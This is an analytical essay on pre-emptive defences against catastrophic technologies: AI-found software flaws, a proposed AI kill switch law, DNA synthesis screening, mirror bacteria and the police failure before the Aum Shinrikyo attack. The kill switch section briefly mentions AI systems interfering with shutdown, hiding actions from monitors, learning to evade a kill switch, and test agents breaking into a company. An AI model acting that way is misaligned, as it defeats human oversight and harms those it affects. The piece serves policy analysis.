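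Anthropic expected that another company would need six to eighteen months to release a model comparable to Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but the lead lasted about three weeks. On 30 April, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted that anyone could use the OpenAI model, although the public version had strict safeguards.

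A planner could have seen that the lead might be short. In February the UK AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November.

How many flaws defenders fixed depended largely on who maintained the code. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026. Companies using a weaker public model on their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. But volunteers maintain much of the open-source software the internet depends on, and by 22 May they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Reports arrived faster than the volunteers could handle them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

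Progress since then has been slow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed figures to other developers showing that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws of every severity by 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched out of 5,087, so the share had risen only from 6 to 12 per cent. Its models had by then flagged 37,966 possible flaws, most of which nobody had reviewed. A patch also protects only the computers on which it is installed.

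Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck is harsher, writing in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's public register marks only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 of them since September. He also objects that the project moves the work of checking onto volunteers. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Outside firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but the company sends many reports to maintainers without that review, so volunteers spend time on false alarms that they could have spent on real flaws.

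Garrity adds that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws he credits to Anthropic, and he doubts the danger was ever as great as the launch suggested. But attackers would also have exploited few of these flaws if defenders had fixed them in time (the warning paradox), so the low figure can't show which explanation is right.

The project may also have helped attackers, because a patch shows them where the flaw was. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, warned in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that anyone who studies a patch gets "a complete blueprint" for attacking computers that haven't been updated. The alliance expected attackers to benefit more than defenders in the near term, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). But similar models were weeks away, and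 people using them would have found many of the same flaws without reporting them.

Anthropic had shortened the time needed to find flaws, but the longest delay was in repairing them. It has since spent more on repair, including a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). If it had paid and trained maintainers before April, they could have used more of the three weeks.

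### A way to switch AI systems off

A shutdown stops an AI system whatever it is doing, whereas a patch removes one weakness. A shutdown may have to take effect within minutes, too soon for the company or the government to make arrangements during the emergency. The company needs to have tested its controls beforehand, and the government needs to know already whom to call and what it may order.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That month Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives to make shutdown controls compulsory. The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to cut off particular users, stop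 the system from answering anyone, or shut it down completely.

The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps once it decided that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown, and an AI system hiding its actions from those monitoring it. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

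The bill would have companies prepare early, but the government could intervene only late. Before an incident, officials could require a company to have the controls but could not order it to use them. Some listed incidents, such as an AI system concealing what it can do, might come well before any serious harm, but others are already disasters. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is too long if the damage takes a week. An agreed trigger that required the company to slow the system down at the first sign of trouble would save time, and under the bill officials would have to consider graduated steps of that kind.

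The definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The exclusion makes sense because developers need to provoke bad behaviour safely, but it is unclear from the text what happens when a system escapes from a test. A company also cannot switch off copies that other people run on their own machines. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) mentions two further worries, that the government would still depend on companies' cooperation and that future models may learn to get round the switch. The second worry is a reason to build controls outside the model, for example in the data centre's power supply and network.

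Using an AI kill switch is far more disruptive than keeping one ready. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concern that businesses relying on frontier models would lose them without notice. To address this, the bill calls for considering whether to move users to a backup or an earlier version. Like the switch, these alternatives have to exist beforehand, and a hospital that has never rehearsed the change may find that it doesn't work. Without backups, officials will be reluctant to order a shutdown and will take longer to decide.

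In August, Rep. Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill by the end of the year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A law that fines a company for not having a kill switch is coercive, unlike the company's voluntary decision to build one, but it is far milder than a ban.

### Regretting a defence that nobody needed

Supporters of such defences often call them the choice a government would regret least if the threat turned out to be unreal. Regret here means how much worse a choice turns out than the best available one would have been. The earlier example of the stockpile and the war gives these figures, in the same units of harm:

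| Choice | Regret if the threat is unreal | Regret if the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a clear sign | 0 | 53,600 |
| Buy the stockpile | 150 | 28,750 |
| Go to war | 1,400 | 0 |

Taken literally, the claim is false, because doing nothing is the least regretted choice if the threat proves unreal. The stockpile offers some protection and costs little if the worry was groundless. A planner should not simply avoid the largest possible regret, because the table leaves out how likely the threat is, and that rule would favour war. Cheney's doctrine had the same problem. At a probability of 2 per cent, the average regret is 1,072 for waiting, 722 for the stockpile and 1,372 for war. The stockpile remains the best choice until the probability passes about 4 per cent.

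The result depends on the defence being harmless. Suppose a replicator shield cost as much as the stockpile but had a 1 per cent chance of destroying what it was meant to protect. If the threat turned out not to be real, the shield would have a regret of 1,150, nearly as bad as the war. Respirators and sewage sequencing are easily harmless enough for the result to hold.

It also depends on the defence working. If attack is so much easier than defence that the stockpile has only a 6 per cent chance of preventing the loss, barely better than a late response, the stockpile is worth buying only when the probability of the threat exceeds 15 per cent. Finney made this kind of complaint about replicators. When a defence is that weak, money is better spent on delaying the attacker or on helping survivors recover.

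Defences can show an enemy where to strike, as software patches do. An attacker can work out from a published list of stocked vaccines which diseases they would not stop. Esvelt's respirators and lamps reveal less, because they work in much the same way against every airborne virus. He would advertise defences once they exist, since even an undeterrable actor may abandon an attack that is certain to fail.

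A rival may also see defences as preparation for attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences to two sites each, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Biological defences can cause the same suspicion. A government that quietly vaccinates its soldiers against a rare disease may appear to be planning to spread it. Clean air in schools and offices is less alarming, since it gives an army no particular advantage. Esvelt wants countries to share what their sequencing finds, which would give a rival the same warning at the same time.

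## Restricting a dangerous technology before anyone misuses it

If a defence would come too late or work too badly, a government can try to keep the means of attack from attackers. It doesn't know who the attacker will be, so it has to restrict everybody. Officials look for something that misuse requires, such as a material, machine, piece of knowledge or service, and make anyone who wants it get a licence or pass a check. This is coercion, and nearly all the people it affects have done nothing wrong, but most face only some paperwork and a delay.

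Bostrom uses the atomic bomb to show when restricting a dangerous technology can work. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. That helped governments limit its spread, and more than seventy years after Hiroshima only nine states had one. Bostrom then imagines a world in which anybody could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban glassmaking and confiscate batteries, but old panes would remain for a long time, people would hide batteries, and no civilisation can run without metal. Secrecy would fail too, because the discoverer could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret.

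Most technologies fall somewhere between these two cases, and many become more like the second as they get cheaper. Bostrom expects that some will need experts and special equipment for their first few years. During that time, vetting the staff of a few kinds of laboratory could keep the technology away from destructive people while the government prepares more lasting controls. He would also discourage research that removes useful obstacles, such as research into enriching uranium in smaller plants, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for bombs being easier to build.

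### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology is easiest to restrict before anyone depends on it, but that is also when people know least about the harm it will do. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time the harm is apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Companies have invested in the technology by then, and people have arranged their work and habits around it.

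A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, tests the dilemma against forty years of regulation and finds it real but far from hopeless. Regulators did make carmakers cut emissions, though only after millions of polluting cars were on the road. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, so regulators can foresee much of it. Nuclear power stations were harder to understand but easier to control, because there were few of them and competent organisations ran them. Regulators have also done well with risks that come from research itself. They have struggled when the harm arose in a new way, when it depended on how people responded, or when the technology was a broad, loosely defined set of abilities.

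But the article concedes that catching up late works only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. A technology that could devastate the world within a week does not meet that condition, so success with cars gives little reason to expect success with such a technology.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can later correct, for instance by keeping several technical options open. This advice also applies to restrictions. A licensing rule that lapses after two years unless renewed is easier to correct than a permanent ban.

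Another response to the timing problem is to learn more at the early stage. Bostrom calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that a driver who can't repair a car takes it to a mechanic who knows which parts tend to fail. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and mark the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He admits that the map would be enormously complex, but puts the burden of proof on those who call it impossible. A more awkward problem is that a map detailed enough to help regulators might also help attackers.

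### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it to them. In 2002, scientists in New York announced that they had made poliovirus from ordered pieces, without starting from an existing virus. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the best place to intervene against engineered pandemics. It reports a comparison of synthetic DNA with more than 200 alternatives, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Nearly every route to an engineered virus passes through synthetic DNA, and only about 200 companies make the longer, gene-length pieces. A DNA order also shows what the buyer wants, whereas an order for petri dishes reveals almost nothing.

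Screening software compares each order with known "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous germs or toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether the purpose makes sense, then fill the order, refuse it or report it. They can't refuse every match, because vaccine researchers need some of the same sequences.

Companies began voluntary nucleic acid screening in the early 2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the later changes. A 2024 framework would have made screening a condition of federal research grants, but President Trump withdrew it in May 2025 and ordered a replacement by August. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

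The new policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious orders. The government's standards institute, NIST, will test the screening software instead of relying on companies' claims about it. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These will have to block any job that approved software hasn't cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use.

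This mild restriction will take effect 25 years after the polio experiment, even though much of the industry wanted it. It won't cover anyone who doesn't take federal money, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of US research on human pathogens is not federally funded. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover every supplier, but neither had passed by mid-November.

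Elsewhere, Britain has guidance on screening, and New Zealand has introduced a bill. The proposed EU Biotech Act would make screening compulsory, but the position ministers agreed in June was on a companion directive about other matters (ESWI, *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may spread anyway, because foreign companies want American customers. According to IFP, a German supplier bought better screening software for this reason.

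Tests have found large gaps in screening. In 2024, Esvelt and two colleagues placed disguised orders related to a regulated virus, and 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill them. An industry consortium replied that the suppliers knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at MIT, and that its members had screened correctly. Screening software does better on straightforward cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* describes a blind NIST test in which every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences. In 2025, researchers showed that AI could redesign proteins so that some tools missed them, then helped write a patch that left about 3 per cent undetected.

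Good screening software exists for known dangers, so the main weakness is that many companies don't use it. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip screening may win the order. He also says one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work. IFP disagrees, as long as buyers can't tell which companies screen.

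Suppose 80 per cent of companies screen orders and 90 per cent of those would catch a dangerous one. An attacker who picks a company at random then has a 72 per cent chance of being caught. If companies only refuse the order and the attacker tries three of them, the chance that all three refuse is 37 per cent (0.72³). If only 20 per cent of companies screened, it would be less than 1 per cent, which helps explain why IFP's more detailed model found almost no benefit from patchy screening. A company that reports the first suspicious order to the police gives the attacker no second try, so reporting matters as much as refusing.

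IFP cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars, to support its case. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had a transmitter, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. The comparison is imperfect, since car thieves want money and an undeterrable actor does not fear prison, though even that actor would want to avoid arrest before the attack.

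The new US policy may work against this advantage. Grant holders have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker who also knows could buy from one that isn't. IFP warns against publishing such lists for this reason. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove the problem within the country.

Monrad and colleagues, who fund much of the effort to spread screening, accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that it may become less robust than they had hoped. New laboratory techniques and AI agents have already made some current checks inadequate. Monrad and colleagues are working on improvements, but say they would give screening a lower priority if the technology changed enough.

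### Agreeing not to create mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same set of forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it either.

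In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists called in the journal *Science* for nobody to create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed they would be safe, and asked funders to refuse work with that aim. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and some of them, including Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells themselves. Nobody had observed any harm, because no mirror organism exists. They reasoned from immunology, ecology and experiments with mirror molecules, and published a long technical report so that others could check the argument.

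Mirror bacteria are about as favourable a case as Collingridge's dilemma allows. The scientists could predict much of the danger from existing biology, and no industry yet depended on the bacteria. They did not seek to restrict most research on individual mirror molecules, including possible medicines that the body breaks down slowly. If they are wrong about the danger, people will have lost some knowledge and whatever uses mirror cells might have had. In the decision rule, *C* is modest and *d* is close to zero, so even a small probability of catastrophe justifies the restriction.

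In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop. Some want to stop well before a complete cell, which would give more warning but block more useful research. The chemist Ting Zhu argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism is too far off to justify halting research on mirror molecules.

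Governments have moved more slowly, and no treaty bans mirror bacteria by name. The Biological Weapons Convention covers only weapons, so it would not stop a scientist who made mirror bacteria out of curiosity. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The policy covers work on any biological agent that risks certain outcomes, such as disrupting immune responses, if the consequences for society could be serious. It no longer depends mainly on a list of known germs, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains. The policy seems broad enough to include mirror bacteria, though a privately funded laboratory might escape it.

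### AI restrictions based on evidence and on forecasts

Regulators have done worst with technologies that, like AI, cover a broad set of abilities with no clear boundary. A model that explains biology to students may also help somebody make a weapon, and tests give only a rough estimate of how much it would help.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before. Its policy required them for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a weapons-related trial, people using the model wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those written by people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model would make a real attack easier, but it could no longer rule that out, so it added filters for a narrow range of weapons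 questions and tightened security against theft of the model. Most customers would hardly have noticed these changes, which made acting on an uncertain result fairly easy to justify.

The US government went much further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary scheme giving the government early access to top models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Outsiders cannot easily separate what officials had observed from what they feared, because the administration was still refusing in early November to release information on the testing framework, according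 to The Information.

In November 2026, Anthropic openly relied on a forecast to declare that a threshold in its safety policy had been met. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and the company counts it as met if it either observes the speed-up or expects it. In a securities filing on 10 November, it cited expected future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check how close the company had come to meeting the threshold on observed evidence.

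In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' AI had already found weaknesses in encryption. Attacks using such findings were expected but had not yet happened. On 5 December the companies announced restricted access and new safeguards, but no pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

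Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to intervene earlier still. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 and not yet law, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, which nobody has observed. It would also pause advanced AI development and ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Listing precursors is sensible in principle, because a ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence might come too late. But the traits have to distinguish dangerous systems from ordinary ones, and an article in *Reason* says the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. In November, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

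### Triggers agreed in advance

A government that restricts AI based on a forecast may suppress something harmless, but if it waits for harm, it may act too late. Agreeing in advance on what would trigger restrictions partly avoids both problems. The AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky promotes this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Sceptics can sign such an agreement too, since they expect the restrictions never to be triggered.

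The trigger for a restriction has to go off early enough for the safeguard to be ready in time. Suppose a safeguard takes ten months to build and the dangerous ability doubles every five months. The trigger must then go off at a quarter of the dangerous level, two doublings before the ability reaches it. If progress becomes twice as fast, those two doublings take only five months and the safeguard arrives five months late. A company therefore needs to revise its trigger whenever the pace of progress changes, as METR's estimate suggests it has at Anthropic.

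A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. In 2004, Congress made it a serious crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, and the law determined what counted as smallpox partly by how much of the smallpox genetic sequence a virus shared. As Epstein and colleagues recount, this definition arguably included the harmless virus used in smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a felony, and a federal advisory board recommended repeal in 2006. A list of named germs has the opposite fault of covering too little, because it leaves out new germs.

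Tests of whether a system is dangerous sometimes give no clear answer, as Anthropic found in 2025. A policy that requires proof of danger would then impose no safeguards, while one that requires proof of safety may make developers add them to many harmless systems. Requiring proof of safety is reasonable for a narrow filter but much harder to defend for a ban, so a policy should specify in advance what happens when the result is uncertain.

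The people who run the test may also have reasons to overlook the danger. Anthropic wrote its own thresholds, and shortly before releasing Opus 4 it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. METR later said the company's August 2026 risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. An outside evaluator helps only if it can see the evidence and someone is required to act on its findings.

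### The costs of restriction

DNA screening costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. IFP cites British research that estimates a benefit of £3.50 for every £1 spent. That estimate depends on a guess about how likely an attack is, because nobody is known to have built a biological weapon with synthetic DNA. Checking customers by hand takes time and delays some legitimate orders, but one study found that AI assistance cut the cost of checking each customer from about $14 to just over $1.

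Restrictions can hinder the people working on defences. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* notes that someone developing a vaccine needs the same dangerous sequences as someone planning an attack. A licence can be granted to the vaccine developer and refused to the attacker, but a complete withdrawal stops both. While Anthropic's two models were off the market, nobody could use them to repair software or attack it.

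Work can also move to countries without the restriction. About a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, so a strict American rule on its own could send some customers there. American rules can also spread abroad, as the German supplier shows, but that depends on the size of the American market, and a government that restricts a small field has no such influence.

If officials don't publish their reasons, outsiders can't tell a sound precaution from a mistake or a favour to a competitor. When secrecy is necessary, as it was for Bostrom's imaginary physicist, officials could still show their evidence to independent reviewers with security clearance and publish it once the danger has passed.

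Delay also postpones the technology's benefits. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) deals mainly with people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He calculates that they might live about 1,400 years if superintelligence ended ageing and most disease. On those figures, building it raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to roughly 40 years.

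That sum compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it is little help in deciding whether to wait a few years. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. On the same assumptions, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards the technology and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers have a real system to study. This addresses the lack of early knowledge, which is one half of Collingridge's dilemma, but it depends on companies and governments still being able to stop at that point. People who also count future generations have reason to wait longer, since a short delay would do those generations little harm, whereas extinction would prevent them from ever existing.

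The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that restricting AI is the right approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. They also argue that limiting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the technology. A model asked to write a marketing email often has no way to identify the sender as a fraudster, but an email filter can stop fraudulent messages from any source.

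Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms that come often and leave time to adapt. They expect AI to change society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly, which would give people years to build defences. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt AI, and a fast pandemic would leave no time to build missing defences. IFP values DNA screening for much the same reason that Narayanan and Kapoor value resilience. It expects vaccines and protective equipment to provide lasting protection, but making enough for billions of people will take years, and screening could keep some attackers from getting what they need in the meantime.

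## Policing individuals and small groups before an attack

Criminal law relies heavily on deterrence. The prospect of prison puts most people off serious crime, and the police look for the rest after they offend. That is not enough against an undeterrable actor with a weapon of mass destruction. If a thousand people in a country are tempted to destroy a city and the certainty of punishment stops all but one of them, the country still loses a city. The police have to find that one person during preparations for the attack.

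Bostrom thinks the police's chances of preventing an attack depend on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from activities society wants to allow. Police have many chances to notice a team that needs a year and a specially equipped building, but almost none to notice someone who needs only an afternoon at a kitchen sink.

### Offences, tip-offs and informants

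Police usually can't arrest someone for attempting a crime until the person is close to committing it. Legislators have allowed earlier arrests for terrorism. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2006 made it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to do anything in preparation for a terrorist act. Renting a van is enough if prosecutors can prove it was meant for an attack.

Because intent is hard to prove, other laws focus on possession. In the United States it is a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Such a law works well for materials with few innocent uses, but it would not work against Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, since everybody owns those.

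Suppliers are often the first to notice something odd. In 2011 a company in North Carolina told the FBI about a suspicious chemical order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. Agents found bomb-making materials and notes on possible targets, and a court sentenced him to life in prison. But a tip-off only helps if someone follows it up. Around the same time, Norwegian customs gave the country's security service a list of people who had bought chemicals from a Polish firm. The list included Anders Breivik, but the service took no action against him before he killed 77 people that July. His purchase was small and legal, so understandably nobody thought it urgent.

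Informants can reveal what a purchase is for, but a lone attacker may tell no one, and an informant may create the plot. In 2009 an FBI informant offered James Cromitie, a poor man from Newburgh, New York, $250,000 to take part in bombing synagogues, and the FBI supplied fake bombs. The judge who sentenced Cromitie and three other men to 25 years each later ordered their release, finding that the FBI had invented the conspiracy.

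American courts reject a defence of entrapment if prosecutors show that the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. Supporters of these stings argue that a man who accepts a bomb from an informant might have accepted one from a terrorist. Their argument gets stronger as weapons become easier to make, since men like Cromitie are harmless mainly because they lack the means to attack. But agencies also count such cases as attacks they prevented, and anyone who relies on that count will overestimate how many people are plotting.

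### What Japanese police knew about Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. Their leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that only his followers would survive a coming Armageddon. The police had been gathering evidence against the sect for months and planned to search its buildings on 22 March.

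Aum had been violent for years. In 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who opposed the sect, along with his wife and baby son. A follower tipped off the police, who failed to solve the case. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, describes attempts to release botulinum toxin in central Tokyo in April 1990 and June 1993, neither of which hurt anyone.

At the end of June 1993, neighbours of the Aum sect's Tokyo headquarters complained of a foul smell, and then of mist coming from the roof. Members refused to let inspectors in. Officials refrigerated a fluid sample, but a laboratory did not find anthrax in it until after 1999 (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004, *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*). The authorities already suspected Aum of abducting former members and critics, but they had no strong evidence and no reason to look for germs.

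In March 1994 the sect tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group with sarin but contaminated its own attackers instead, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (2016). On 27 June it killed seven people by releasing sarin in Matsumoto, beside the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule on a lawsuit against it.

The police now knew that somebody had made a nerve agent, but they suspected a local resident named Kono, who kept chemicals at home, though none that could have caused the deaths. *The Sentencing of Asahara* records that the Nagano police did not formally apologise to him until 2002. Suspecting Kono drew attention away from other explanations, so the police raised a false alarm about him and also missed the threat from Aum.

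Twelve days after the Matsumoto attack, a strong smell spread from Aum's compound near Mount Fuji. Members turned the police away, and the police did not pursue the matter, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

By early August, different police forces each had some of the evidence pointing to Aum. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who headed the criminal affairs bureau of Japan's National Police Agency (NPA), lists this evidence. Investigators had learned that a judge in the Aum lawsuit was among the Matsumoto casualties, and that a buyer linked to the sect had acquired chemicals that could be used to make sarin. Kanagawa police had found a mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter printed before the attack. In late September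 they told the NPA about the fumes near the compound. The NPA ordered soil samples in October, and on 16 November its laboratory reported sarin residue.

This was strong evidence of capability, and the Matsumoto attack was a good reason to fear hostile intent. But senior officers worried that raiding a sarin plant would kill their own people, and they needed protective clothing from the military. The three forces with cases against Aum were too small to carry out the raid. Tokyo's police had the specialists but no jurisdiction, because they knew of no Aum crime in the capital. Testing the sample in the refrigerator might have revealed such a crime.

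Japan also had no specific law against making or possessing sarin until April 1995. The planners therefore based the search on two cases in which Aum had held people captive, and they lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in either. Kakimi gave the dates that followed in interviews reported in The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025):

| Date | What the police decided |
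|---|---|
| 25 November 1994 | Send 600 investigators to search within two to three months |
| 15 December | After an hour's discussion, postpone the search as premature |
| 24 February 1995 | Search in early March with about 3,000 investigators |
| 17 March | Search on 22 March, though the date is not final |
| 19 March | Nothing, because senior officers disagree about the arrangements |

Tokyo's police joined the investigation only after Aum abducted a man in the capital on 28 February. Kakimi had planned to set the date for the raids on what turned out to be the day of the attack.

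The search went ahead on 22 March, 126 days after the laboratory's report. A search three days earlier would have preceded the attack, but Aum attacked in response to the police. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan recounts that the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun had revealed the sarin residue on its front page on 1 January. *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, states that such reports made Asahara expect a raid, and that he ordered the attack to prevent it. Six Aum followers also belonged to Tokyo's police force and may have warned him. If the police had planned the same search for 10 March, Aum might have attacked earlier. Warning time can depend on what the defender does and on who finds out about it.

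A small, secret search in November would have had a better chance of surprising the sect, although Aum had more sarin then than in March. The newspaper story helped to provoke the attack but also made the attack less deadly, because Aum destroyed most of its stock after the story and later made a fresh, impure batch in a hurry. Experts told the Senate staff that without such mistakes the attack could have killed tens of thousands.

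Kakimi now thinks the police could have searched before they finished investigating. "We didn't expect an attack," he told The Japan Times (2025). But in January 1995, according to the Senate staff, Olson judged the Matsumoto attack to be a rehearsal and predicted that the next sarin attack would be in the Tokyo subway.

After the attack, the police quickly found grounds to arrest members, including riding stolen bicycles, running red lights and failing to return a library book, and they held more than 300 by early May, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported. They could have made some of these arrests earlier, so a lack of legal powers explains only part of the delay. But using that tactic before the attack would have meant jailing many people who knew nothing about sarin, based on the judgement of police who had just wrongly suspected Kono.

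### Screening a whole population

Aum attracted attention because it was a large organisation with a compound, angry neighbours and many victims. One person working at home might attract none, so a government might want to check everybody. Suppose a country of 60 million people contains 60 plotters, which is one in a million. A screening program flags 99 per cent of the plotters and, by mistake, 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It will catch about 59 plotters and flag about 60,000 innocent people:

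| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 | 1,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 600 | 10 |

Bostrom thinks a frightened public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To meet that ratio, the program could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in the example. Bostrom also mentions jailing anyone who seems more than 1 per cent likely to attempt to destroy a city, which allows at most 99 innocent people per plotter.

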